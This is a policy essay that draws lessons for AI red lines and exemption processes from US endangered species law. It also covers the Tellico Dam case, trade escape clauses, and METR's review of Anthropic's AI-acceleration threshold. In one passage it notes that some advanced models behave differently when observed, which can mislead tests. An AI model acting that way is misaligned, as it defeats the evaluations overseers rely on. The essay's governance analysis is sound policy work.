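# Designing AI red lines with narrow exemption processes: what US endangered species law shows

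## The species law and the idea of an AI red line

The Endangered Species Act, passed by Congress in 1973, is the main US law against extinction. Two federal agencies run it, the Fish and Wildlife Service for land and freshwater species and the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine species. Section 7 of the Act forbids federal agencies to take any action that is likely to wipe out a protected species. Since 1978, a committee of senior officials has been able to exempt individual projects from that prohibition.

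An AI red line is a similar prohibition, under which nobody may build, release or use a certain kind of AI, however large the expected benefit. Its drafters must decide whether anyone may grant exceptions, and on what terms. American officials have worked with that problem under the species law for nearly fifty years.

### From listing to biological opinion

Section 7 protects a species only after one of the two wildlife services puts it on the federal list, either as endangered (in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant part of its range) or as threatened (likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future). The services can start the listing process themselves, and any member of the public can petition them to do so. They must use the best scientific and commercial data available, and the Act does not let them weigh the costs of listing, so they decide only whether the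 species is in danger, not what its protection is worth. They publish a proposal, take comments and normally issue a final rule within a year.

The Act penalises anyone who kills or harms individual animals of a listed species. Section 7, by contrast, binds only federal agencies. They must ensure that nothing they authorise, fund or carry out is likely to jeopardise a listed species' continued existence or ruin its critical habitat, the area that the services have designated as essential to it. Because the duty covers what agencies authorise, it also affects many private projects, such as mines and pipelines that need federal permits. A legal finding of jeopardy means that an action would probably threaten the existence of the species as a whole. An action that kills some animals without appreciably reducing the species' chance of survival and recovery does not amount to jeopardy.

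Agencies meet this duty through consultation, in which they ask the relevant wildlife service how a planned action would affect listed species. If the agency concludes that harm is unlikely and the service agrees in writing, consultation ends. Otherwise, formal consultation follows, normally for up to 90 days, and the service then has 45 days to write its conclusion, called a biological opinion. During consultation, the agency may not commit money or other resources in a way that would rule out a different design.

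A biological opinion can clear the action or find jeopardy. If it finds jeopardy, the service is expected to offer a reasonable and prudent alternative if there is one, meaning a changed version of the action that would achieve its purpose without jeopardy. The change might affect the season, size or extent of the work. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2017 report *Endangered Species Act (ESA)*, agencies are usually willing to make the change, and almost all projects that go through consultation proceed, modified where necessary. According to the Department of the Interior's page *Endangered Species Committee*, planning, consultation and mitigation resolve most conflicts.

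An invented case shows the sequence. The Army Corps of Engineers, which maintains the country's shipping channels, wants to deepen eight miles of a river so that loaded grain barges can use it all year. A listed mussel lives in the gravel along that stretch and almost nowhere else. The Corps surveys the riverbed and finds 40,000 mussels, two thirds of them in one bed at mile five. It cannot call the effect negligible, so formal consultation begins. Four months later the Fish and Wildlife Service issues a biological opinion that finds jeopardy, because the dredging would bury the bed at mile five and leave too few mussels elsewhere for the species to recover. The Service also offers an alternative, dredging the other seven miles in winter only and sending barges past mile five through an existing side channel. The Corps accepts, although this costs $9 million more and the grain shippers must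 wait another year.

If the mussels were spread evenly along all eight miles, the Service might find that no version of the project avoids jeopardy. The Corps would then have to drop the plan or seek an exemption, which is permission under the Act to do what the Act otherwise forbids. Only the federal agency, the governor of the state, or a company whose permit an agency refused because of Section 7 can apply. The Endangered Species Committee, made up of six senior federal officials and a member for the affected states, decides whether to grant the exemption. The committee is nicknamed the "God Squad" and has had very few cases.

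### What counts as an AI red line

The best-known definition of an AI red line comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign run by two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society. Its organisers define red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", which rules out an exemption process. A more workable definition for someone drafting a law is a binding rule that nobody may do a certain thing, whatever the expected benefit, without a formal exemption. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act also had no exceptions until 1978, when the Supreme Court enforced it against a nearly finished dam and Congress amended the law to allow exemptions.

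Red lines also differ in what they prohibit. A limit on use forbids people to do a certain thing with an AI system but leaves the system itself lawful. The European Union's AI Act, for example, bans social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment. The same software might be lawful for another use, such as sorting warehouse stock.

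A capability red line forbids building or releasing a system that can do a named dangerous thing, even if nobody has yet done it. It needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the rule applies. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has a similar rule, which the campaign's organisers quote. Once a model passes a critical level of skill at cyberattack, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This is weaker than a red line as defined above, because the pause ends when the company has met its own standard.

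The distinction matters for exemptions because a mistaken exemption from a capability red line may be permanent. If a city misuses a scoring system, a regulator can order it to stop, which ends most of the harm. But if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can copy them, and no order will bring the copies back. Actual proposals do not always keep the two categories separate. The campaign's list of example red lines puts "superhuman persuasion" under uses, but the proposed ban applies only to systems whose persuasive ability demonstrably exceeds that of human experts, so a regulator would have to measure the ability before enforcing the ban. The examples also apply at different stages. The one on weapons of mass destruction would prohibit deployment, while the one on self-replicating systems would prohibit development as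 well.

### Law, company policy and proposals

Few AI red lines are law. The clearest are the AI Act's prohibited practices, which have applied since February 2025 and bind anyone who offers or uses such systems in the European Union. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places already has a form of exemption, for a few listed purposes and normally with prior approval from a court or an independent authority. All of these prohibitions limit use. The Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it names no capability at which development must stop. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty, is written in technology-neutral terms.

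Some limits on AI are only political commitments, which no court can enforce. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the presidents of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

Limits on AI capability are mostly company policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that ties certain dangerous capabilities to stricter safeguards or a halt, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul leading developers pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each company can change its own rules. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued by civil society groups in September 2026, objects that the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". (RSI is recursive self-improvement,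 AI that improves itself.) The equivalent under the species law would be the Corps of Engineers writing its own biological opinions.

The rest are proposals, including some of the most discussed. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, would require developers to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Section 7 similarly requires the agency that wants to act to ensure the species' safety. A ban on autonomous weapons is also still a proposal. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, repeated his call for states to open negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

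### The Global Call and its deadline

CeSIA and The Future Society launched the Global Call on 22 September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly's high-level week, to try to turn such proposals into an agreement between governments. It had more than 200 prominent signatories at launch and over 300 by the middle of 2026, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to make the lines operational, with robust means of enforcement. They endorsed no particular list, which the organisers expected scientists and diplomats to write. The organisers thought a treaty should have a clear list of prohibitions, verification that outsiders could audit, and an independent body to oversee it. The minimum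 they had in mind for the end of 2026 was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that would launch them.

Governments moved during 2026, though mostly towards something looser than the Global Call wanted. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders and ministers of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. They asked UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. This is close to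 what the Global Call wanted, but the leaders did not propose any thresholds, and the consequence of crossing one would be that states meet.

On 9 November President Macron of France gathered governments and companies in Paris. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl. They promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, mechanisms for shutting models down (including during training) and the sharing of information about serious incidents, but they named no red line or shared threshold. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, co-organiser of the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacked teeth, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The complaint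 is fair, but the evaluation framework could be useful, since governments can hardly share a threshold without a common way to test for it.

Two weeks after Paris, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, in the words of allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted them to finish it within a year, so his target date is well past the Global Call's deadline. As of early December 2026, the agreement that the campaign asked for does not exist.

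### Why compare the two, and where the comparison is weak

Section 7 and an AI red line both prohibit a harm that may be irreversible. Extinction is permanent, and so, perhaps, is the release of a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The benefits of the prohibition are spread across the whole public, and most people will never know that they gained. The financial costs fall on identifiable parties, such as barge operators who lose a season or a company that may not sell a finished model. These parties have every reason to seek an exception and can put a figure on what refusal costs them. The Congressional Research Service observes that protecting the species is rarely the chief issue in disputes over the species law, which tend to intensify an older and larger struggle over land or water. A fight over an AI exemption would probably also be a fight over market share or military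 advantage.

No published work appears to compare endangered species law and AI red lines in full, so most lessons drawn from one for the other are inferences. Lessons about measurement need particular care. Deciding whether an action jeopardizes a species takes judgement, but a biologist can at least count mussels and map their beds. In December 2025 The Future Society brought 76 experts from 16 countries together in London to discuss red lines, and its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records how hard they found it to set thresholds for AI. AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, and the improvement is continuous, so any cut-off will look arbitrary and somebody will contest it. Tests can also mislead, because some advanced models behave differently when they are being observed.

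Foreign competition is the next difficulty. When Section 7 stops a dam in one American state, no rival country gains by building it instead. A developer or government that respects a capability red line, however, may see a competitor abroad cross it. Participants in the London meeting regarded coordination between the United States and China as a prerequisite for any universal red line on runaway capability, and thought it would be hard to achieve in the present climate. They also expected governments and companies to invoke national security, arguing that winning the race serves everyone. The species law has a national security clause too, but its drafters did not have to plan for this kind of competition.

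Timing is also a problem for AI. The statute can allow about six months between an exemption application and the Committee's decision because a river changes little during a consultation. Developers, however, replace or update their models within weeks. A model can acquire new abilities after release, and efficiency gains can let developers reach the same ability with far less computing power, which undermines any threshold based on the amount of computing used. If a board took six months to decide on an AI exemption, the system in the application might no longer be the one in use.

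## Should a red line allow exemptions at all?

The drafter of a red line must first decide whether the law should allow any exemptions. Congress has tried both approaches for endangered species, and it abandoned the absolute prohibition within five months after the Supreme Court enforced it.

### The snail darter case

A 1966 statute required federal agencies to protect threatened wildlife only "insofar as is practicable" and consistent with their main purposes. The 1973 bills for the Endangered Species Act originally had similar wording, and the Sierra Club warned that agencies would use it to put their own purposes first. House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final text. John Dingell, who managed the bill in the House, explained that even the Air Force would have to act if its bombing practice on the Texas coast threatened whooping cranes. The House approved the final version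 by 355 votes to 4, according to Ballotpedia's *History of the Endangered Species Act*. The Act contained a few narrow hardship exemptions, but none for federal agencies.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, had been building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River since 1967. It hoped the new lake would attract industry and visitors, and the project would also add enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. In 1973, four months before the Act passed, David Etnier, a University of Tennessee zoologist, found an unknown fish in the stretch TVA intended to flood. The snail darter was three inches long, needed fast, shallow water over clean gravel, and apparently lived nowhere else. By the time the Interior Department listed it as endangered, in October 1975, TVA had completed 70 to 80 per cent of the project.

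Conservationists sued in 1976. The trial judge agreed that the dam would very probably jeopardise the species but refused to stop it, because the public would lose some $53 million of the $78 million already spent. He reasoned that if the Act applied to Tellico, a fish discovered the day before the gates closed could halt a finished dam, which Congress could not have intended. The appeals court reversed him in January 1977. Its judges saw no way to calculate how much a dam must cost before it is worth more than a species.

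On 15 June 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the appeals court by six votes to three in *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Hill*. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the wording of Section 7 "admits of no exception" and that Congress had meant to halt extinction "whatever the cost". He reasoned that Congress had regarded the value of a species as incalculable, and that a court could hardly weigh that against $100 million even if it had the power to try. TVA also argued that Congress had in effect repealed the Act for this dam by funding it every year. Burger rejected this because legislators who vote for a budget may assume that agencies will spend the money lawfully. He conceded that the result might seem curious, but left any change to Congress. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, had "little doubt" that Congress would change the law, as des Rosiers recounts in *The Exemption Process under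 the Endangered Species Act* (1991).

### How Congress added the exemption

Congress was already considering an exemption process before this ruling, although the ruling was decisive. The appeals court's order had caused a public outcry against the Act, according to *Wildlife Protection*, a 1977 article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*. In April 1978, two months before the ruling, senators held hearings on a bill to create an exemption committee, recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Amending the Endangered Species Act of 1973* (1978). The law professor Pat Parenteau, speaking in Calhoun, Bratspies and colleagues' *Gas, the Gulf, and the "God Squad"* (2026), traces the whole exemption process to the ruling.

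That bill, a compromise between John Culver of Iowa and Howard Baker of Tennessee, reached the Senate floor in July. John Stennis of Mississippi proposed to exempt every project that agencies had begun before the 1973 Act or had more than half finished, and to let agency heads exempt their own projects. Environmentalists likened this to "putting the fox in charge of the hen house", according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Endangered Species Act* (1978), a campaign group's account of the vote. The Senate defeated the proposal by 76 to 22. It also voted 69 to 23 against reducing the number of votes needed for an exemption from five of the committee's seven members to four, according to the group's companion entry, *Endangered Species* (1978). Environmental groups would have preferred to leave the Act alone but accepted the Culver-Baker bill, which passed by 94 to 3.

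The House and Senate then had to agree on one text, and the Act's supporters could not wait because the programme's funding authority ran out on 30 September. Watchbird, a magazine for bird keepers, reported that the Office of Endangered Species closed the next day and laid off 195 people for about 18 days. Members of both houses had proposed exempting Tellico outright, and some wanted to abolish Section 7. The final text instead ordered the new Committee to consider Tellico and Grayrocks, a dam in Wyoming that threatened whooping crane habitat downstream, and exempted both automatically if the Committee did not decide within 90 days. President Carter signed it on 10 November. In his signing statement, *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978* (1978), he called the exemption process "not necessary".

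The automatic exemption reversed the effect of inaction. Under the U.S. Congress' *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978* (1978), the Committee needed five members present to do business and five votes to exempt. In an ordinary case, the prohibition therefore stood if three of the seven members stayed away, but in the Tellico case, their absence until the deadline would have let the dam go ahead without a vote. The members did attend and voted on 23 January 1979, and the Department of the Interior's *Endangered Species Committee Completes Report on Grayrocks and Tellico* (1979) announced their written decision on 8 February, the ninetieth day. The law should not rely on an AI board being as diligent, and should treat an application as refused if the board misses its deadline.

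### The case for an absolute rule

Sinden's *In Defense of Absolutes* (2005) argues for the kind of absolute rule that Congress wrote in 1973. The gains from environmental protection are scattered and the costs fall on a few well-funded companies, she argues, so an official who must balance the two hears mostly from the companies. In her view, cost-benefit analysis makes this worse because it depends on assumptions that the stronger party can keep contesting. She would instead model environmental protections on constitutional rights, which courts do not normally set aside just because a majority would gain. She accepts that political negotiation usually settles the matter even under an absolute rule, but the rule gets the weaker side a hearing in that negotiation because it can credibly threaten to have a court stop the project.

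Much of the Tellico story supports her. When the Interior Department tried to settle the matter informally, TVA insisted that the only alternative was to move the fish to another river, and it kept building. Each month of work added to the sum that the public would lose if a court stopped the dam, and the trial judge relied on that sum when he ruled for TVA. TVA could therefore strengthen its own case for an exception by continuing to build. The dam's benefits were also weaker than the money already spent suggested. *Endangered Species Act Amendments of 1978*, a 1979 article in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, put flood control at less than $1 million a year and power at $3 million, against $38 to $52 million a year from farming and related business if the land stayed in production. Nobody with power over the project had to consider such comparisons until the courts had stopped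 it.

The bargaining of 1978 also fits her account. The absolute rule did not survive, but its defenders negotiated from a Supreme Court victory and won a five-vote requirement and a demanding test. Had Section 7 still said "insofar as is practicable", they would have had little to bargain with. Zygmunt Plater, who argued for the fish in the Supreme Court, later acknowledged the argument that the Committee had strengthened the Act by adding flexibility that was available only through a tough, high-level review. Des Rosiers quotes him with approval.

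After weighing Tellico, the Committee unanimously refused the exemption, which is harder to reconcile with Sinden's argument. *The 1978 Amendments to the Endangered Species Act*, a 1979 article in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, attributes the refusal more to the dam being a poor investment than to concern for the fish. So weighing does not always favour the stronger party, and the outcome depends on who does the weighing and under what rules. The Committee could exempt a project only if its benefits clearly outweighed those of the alternatives, a rule that already favoured refusal. The stronger party did win in the end, when Congress itself exempted the dam later in 1979.

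### The case for a release valve

The opposite argument comes from trade agreements, nearly all of which have an escape clause that lets a government temporarily suspend some of its promises without breaking the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, use a model to explain why governments would want one. Two governments have each promised to keep tariffs low. Each gains something by cheating in any given year, and how much depends on unpredictable pressure from its own industries. Open cheating ends cooperation for good, but a government that invokes the escape clause accepts a penalty, raises its tariff for that year and then returns to the agreement.

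The answer depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose breaking the rule is worth 2 to a government in nine years out of ten, and 12 in the tenth, when a large industry is failing. Leaving the agreement would cost it 10 in lost future trade. (The numbers are invented, and the cost of leaving is fixed for simplicity.) Each year the government chooses the option worth most to it.

| Penalty for invoking the clause | Ordinary year (breaking the rule gains 2) | Bad year (breaking the rule gains 12) | Result |
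|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invokes it, for a net gain of 1 | Invokes it, for a net gain of 11 | The rule never binds |
| 5 | Complies, since invoking would lose 3 | Invokes it, for a net gain of 7 | The rule binds nine years in ten, and the agreement lasts |
| 15 | Complies | Leaves, for a net gain of 2, since invoking would lose 3 | The agreement ends in the first bad year |

Any penalty between 2 and 10 works. It must be larger than the everyday inconvenience of following the rule, or governments will invoke the clause every year, and smaller than the loss from leaving the agreement, or they will leave when the pressure is greatest. An agreement with no escape clause has the same result as the last row. If one year in ten is bad for each of the two governments, the chance that neither has a bad year in a decade is only about 12 per cent.

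The history of world trade rules offers some evidence that an overly burdensome exemption can push people towards easier and less visible ways around the rule. Governments invoked the main escape clause, which obliged them to compensate injured exporters or face retaliation, only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. They used anti-dumping duties, which had neither consequence, more than 2,000 times from 1970 on. Negotiators who preferred the escape clause then made it less burdensome by suspending the right to retaliate for the first three years of each use, and they banned one of the substitutes.

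The 1973 Act had no exemption process, and in 1978 it came under pressure. Congress could always escape the prohibition by rewriting the law, and a quarter of the senators voting on the Stennis amendment were willing to weaken it substantially. The rest kept the prohibition and added a burdensome exemption process, which is roughly what Rosendorff and Milner recommend based on their model. They also expect escape clauses to make agreements easier to conclude, but the 1973 Act passed almost unanimously without one, probably because few members foresaw whom it would restrict. Negotiators of an AI treaty would know which of their companies it would restrict, and some may refuse to sign without an exemption process.

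Tellico also exposes a weakness in the argument that exemptions relieve pressure on a rule. They do so only if they are granted in the cases that create the pressure, and the Committee decided on the merits. Tellico had powerful supporters and a weak economic case, so the Committee refused the exemption and the supporters went back to Congress. A fair exemption process will always face this risk, because the applicants most likely to attack it are those with strong backing and poor arguments, and a committee that gives way to them is no longer applying the law.

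### What follows for capability red lines

The lessons for AI are inferences, and the first concerns who should weigh a model's benefits against its risks. A developer that wants to release a model beyond a capability threshold can produce sales forecasts, letters from hospitals and an estimate of the drugs the model might help discover. Its opponents can offer only the probability, which they cannot measure well, of a disaster that has not happened. The developer also holds most of the test results. If the agency that enforces the red line can weigh benefits against risks case by case, it will rely largely on the developer's figures. This is a severe form of the problem Sinden describes, and it argues for giving the enforcer no power to weigh benefits at all. Any weighing should belong to a separate body that applicants cannot easily reach.

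Tellico seemed absurd to many people because the fish was discovered after the dam's concrete had been poured. Biologists were discovering about one new species of darter a year, so such surprises were predictable in general, but nobody could predict where they would happen. Late discovery is normal with AI, because developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after they have paid to train it. A red line that applies only at release will therefore almost always affect a model that has already been paid for. A drafter can reduce the pressure for exemptions by requiring clearance before a large training run, when the developer has less to lose.

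The trade model suggests that the penalty for using any remaining exemption should be high enough to prevent routine use but low enough that companies still apply. If releasing a model three months early is worth $2 billion to a company, an application fee of $10 million would make exemptions routine, while a fine of $50 billion would lead the company to lobby the legislature instead. Monetary penalties also work poorly when firms differ greatly in wealth. Delay, publication of the test results and a ban on selling the exempted capability would each be a burden even to a rich company. The penalty should also be public, because in the model other parties keep cooperating only if they can see that the party using the escape clause has been penalized.

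The analogy with trade fails for AI exemptions that cannot be reversed. Trading partners accept an escape clause because it is temporary. A government raises its tariff, the failing industry adjusts, and the tariff comes down again. Some AI exemptions could also be temporary. A regulator could let a laboratory run a forbidden model for six months inside a secure facility to design a vaccine, then require it to shut the model down. But if the exemption allows a company to publish the model's weights, the regulator cannot usefully reimpose the rule on that model.

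This is the best reason for giving some AI red lines no exemption. The organisers of the Global Call define all red lines as having none. Rosendorff and Milner observe that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles had no clause for temporary escape, though some arms control treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice. They think leaders could accept this because arms control exposes them to fewer surprises from organised interests at home. An AI treaty would have stakes like a missile treaty's, but the companies it restrained would lobby as hard as any steel industry. A government bound by an absolute rule should therefore expect the kind of pressure Congress faced in 1978.

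The legislature can still override an absolute rule, and it can do so without an application, a record or a test. That risk is worth taking where the harm is permanent and contained use of the system would meet any legitimate need. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pandemic pathogen should probably be absolute, because researchers working on defences could use the model under supervision. A ban on building any system with advanced skill at cyberattack should probably allow exemptions, since the people who protect hospitals and power grids have a plausible claim to such a system, and someone will eventually press that claim in an emergency. A strict exemption process is safer there than a hurried amendment. The ban on publishing weights would also have to be narrow. Section 7 protected every species that might be listed, including ones not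 yet discovered, so it was bound to produce a case that most legislators would not defend.

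## Who finds that the line has been crossed

An exemption process is used only after someone finds that a project breaks the rule. A party that expects to be refused an exemption, or would rather not apply for one, therefore has good reason to try to influence the finding instead. Under US endangered species law, officials have done this by pressuring the scientists and by rewriting the rules that the scientists apply.

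### The builder and the biologist

The wildlife service, not the agency that wants the project, writes the biological opinion and decides whether the project would jeopardize a listed species. The agency describes the project and supplies survey data. Both must use the best scientific and commercial data available. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a suit brought by Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts, the Supreme Court explained that this duty also protects the people whom the Act restricts, because it keeps officials from acting on "speculation or surmise". An agency may legally reject an opinion and go ahead, but few do, because they would then face a lawsuit in which the government's own biologists had contradicted them.

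The separation is incomplete. Political appointees run the departments that contain the two services. The Interior Department contains the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Bureau of Reclamation, which delivers irrigation water, and the offices that lease federal land and seabed for drilling. When the Bureau or one of the leasing offices consults the Fish and Wildlife Service, the agency proposing the action and the agency reviewing it both report to the Secretary of the Interior.

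Julie MacDonald, a civil engineer with no training in biology, was the deputy assistant secretary who oversaw the Fish and Wildlife Service. After an anonymous complaint from one of the Service's employees, the Interior Department's inspector general investigated her. He concluded that she had repeatedly altered scientific field reports to minimise protection and had passed confidential information to private groups that wanted to influence policy, as Eilperin (2007) reported in *Report Faults Interior Appointee*. In one dispute, field biologists put the nesting range of a songbird, the southwestern willow flycatcher, at 2.1 miles. MacDonald wanted 1.8, which would have reduced the area to protect.

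MacDonald resigned in May 2007. The department then revised seven of her rulings, including those on the white-tailed prairie dog and Preble's meadow jumping mouse, according to the news digest *Washington Watchdogs*. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Endangered species rulings tainted*, a second inspector general's report in December 2008 found that she had tainted nearly every decision on protecting species over five years. Most of these decisions concerned listing and critical habitat, which are decided before any consultation. If an official keeps a species off the list, no agency has to consult about it and nobody needs an exemption.

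In *New Inspector General Report on Julie MacDonald et al* (2008), the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates for property owners, thought the inspector general's report mostly described a policy disagreement between an appointee and staff. It quoted his remark that he had found "an enormous policy void", which MacDonald could exploit. That does not excuse altering field reports. But the Act gives the Interior Secretary wide discretion, and where no written standard separates a policy choice from a scientific finding, an appointee can present one as the other. An AI law should state which questions belong to the technical assessors and require anyone who changes their text to sign the change.

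### The Klamath opinions

The dispute over the Klamath River, which runs from Oregon to the sea in northern California, is harder to judge. In April 2001, during a drought, the Fish and Wildlife Service found that the Bureau of Reclamation's irrigation plan would jeopardise two species of sucker in Upper Klamath Lake, and the National Marine Fisheries Service found that it would jeopardise coho salmon downstream. The services wanted more water in both the lake and the river. Reclamation shut off irrigation water to more than a thousand farms, and the farmers' protests became national news.

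The Interior and Commerce departments asked the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to review the biologists' opinions rather than ordering the biologists to change them. In 2007 the *Washington Post* reported that Vice President Dick Cheney had been behind the request. The council's interim report of February 2002 supported most of the services' recommendations but found no sound scientific basis for the higher lake levels and river flows, or for Reclamation's proposal to allow lower ones. The evidence was too weak to justify a change in either direction, so the outcome depended on which side had to prove its case.

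Reclamation then proposed a ten-year plan. The marine service again found jeopardy, but it offered an alternative that postponed the full river flows for eight years. Michael Kelly, the service's lead biologist on the opinion, said that political pressure had shaped it and sought whistleblower protection. In September 2002 tens of thousands of salmon, mostly chinook, died in the lower river, and California's wildlife agency named low flows as one of the causes. Interior's inspector general reported in 2004 finding no evidence of political influence on his own department's decisions. A federal appeals court rejected the early phases of the plan in 2005 because the marine service had not explained how coho, which live for about three years, would survive eight years of reduced flows.

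A request for a second scientific opinion is legitimate, and in this case the reviewers found real weaknesses. Such a request also gives an official who dislikes a finding a respectable way to attack it. An AI law should therefore specify who may request a review and who chooses the reviewers, and should keep the original finding in force until the reviewers report.

### Changing the question

Officials can also change what scientists must find without interfering with their work. The Act penalises anyone who harms a listed animal, and for decades the services have defined harm to include destroying habitat when this actually kills or injures wildlife. The Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995. In April 2025 the services proposed to delete it, arguing that the Act's ban on "taking" animals traditionally meant a deliberate act against particular animals, such as hunting or trapping.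 They also argued that a 2024 Supreme Court decision requires agencies to follow the best reading of a statute rather than any reasonable one. Deleting the definition could reverse the legal finding when a company fells trees in which a listed owl nests, even though the biological facts would be the same.

The first Trump administration rewrote the rules for Section 7 consultations in 2019, and the Biden administration kept much of that text when it revised them in 2024. On 30 March 2026 a federal court in California struck down four of the provisions. Bracewell (2026), a law firm that advises energy companies, explains the ruling in a note to clients.

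One provision let the services count only effects of a project that were "reasonably certain to occur". The court held that this would let them ignore effects that the science supported but could not make certain, although the Act's test is whether jeopardy is *likely*. In the invented case of the river mussels, suppose biologists put the chance that silt from mile four will smother the bed at mile five at 60 per cent. The smothering would be likely but hardly reasonably certain, so the Service could have left it out and cleared the project.

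Another provision let the services rely on an agency's promised mitigation without further evidence of a binding plan. The government argued that a promise to protect wildlife deserves the same credit as any other part of a project. The court replied that agencies must *ensure* that they avoid jeopardy, so the mitigation must be binding or otherwise reasonably certain to happen.

The court also rejected a definition under which damage to critical habitat mattered only if it reduced the value of the habitat "as a whole". The services had wanted to screen out trivial changes, but twenty projects that each ruin 2 per cent of a habitat may each look trivial against the whole and together destroy 40 per cent of it. The fourth provision had freed the services from their duty to ask for a new consultation when circumstances change, and left only the agency running the project responsible for asking.

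Bracewell doubts that the ruling will change much in practice, since the older rules it restored also contained the phrase "reasonably certain to occur". The restored rules may not last. The second Trump administration had already proposed revising them again in November 2025, saying this would end legal confusion and regulatory overreach, and the court refused to wait for the result. The day after the ruling, the Committee exempted Gulf oil and gas drilling from Section 7 on national security grounds, which released operators from the whale protections in a 2025 opinion.

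Each of these provisions has a likely counterpart in an AI rule. A developer will ask the assessor to count only demonstrated dangers and to give credit for safeguards not yet built. It will also compare each new model with the last one approved, so that a series of small steps never adds up to crossing the line. A drafter can prevent this by writing into the statute that assessors must count likely effects, credit only working safeguards and measure every model against a fixed baseline. Congress put the word "likely" into the Act, and the court needed that word to strike the regulation down.

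### When the category itself changes

Honest science can also undo a finding. In January 2025 Ava Ghezelayagh, Thomas Near and colleagues reported in the journal *Current Biology* that the snail darter, the fish that stopped the Tellico Dam, is not a separate species. They compared its genes and anatomy with those of related fish and concluded that it is an eastern population of the stargazing darter, which lives west of the Mississippi. Zygmunt Plater, the lawyer who had defended the fish, objected that merging species like this is an easy way to weaken the Act.

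The study has no legal effect on the fish, which the government took off the list in 2022 after its numbers recovered. It also doesn't show that the 1975 listing was unlawful, because the Act required the government to use the best data available at the time. The Tennessee fish might have qualified for protection even under the new classification, since the 1973 Act defined "species" more broadly than taxonomists did, to include separate groups of the same animal whose members interbreed.

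Categories of AI models will go out of date much faster than categories of species. A test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones in 2024 may no longer do so. The statute should therefore describe the ability it forbids, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and leave the tests to a regulation that the assessors can update. It should also say that a revised test applies to new decisions and does not automatically cancel old ones. Otherwise, developers with unwelcome findings will commission research to show that the category was wrong.

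### Anthropic's threshold and its outside assessors

AI companies mostly judge for themselves whether they have crossed their own limits, without even the partial separation found in the species law. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary framework" and put three new versions into effect between late April and early July 2026. The policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is met if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra computing power, explains the increase (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

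In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. The public learned this because METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had read the private version. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

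METR (2026) had earlier found that the evidence in Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not support the report's conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it. A company that assessed itself would probably have kept the conclusion without correcting the error.

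The larger study came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half staff on it for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised the staff. They attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

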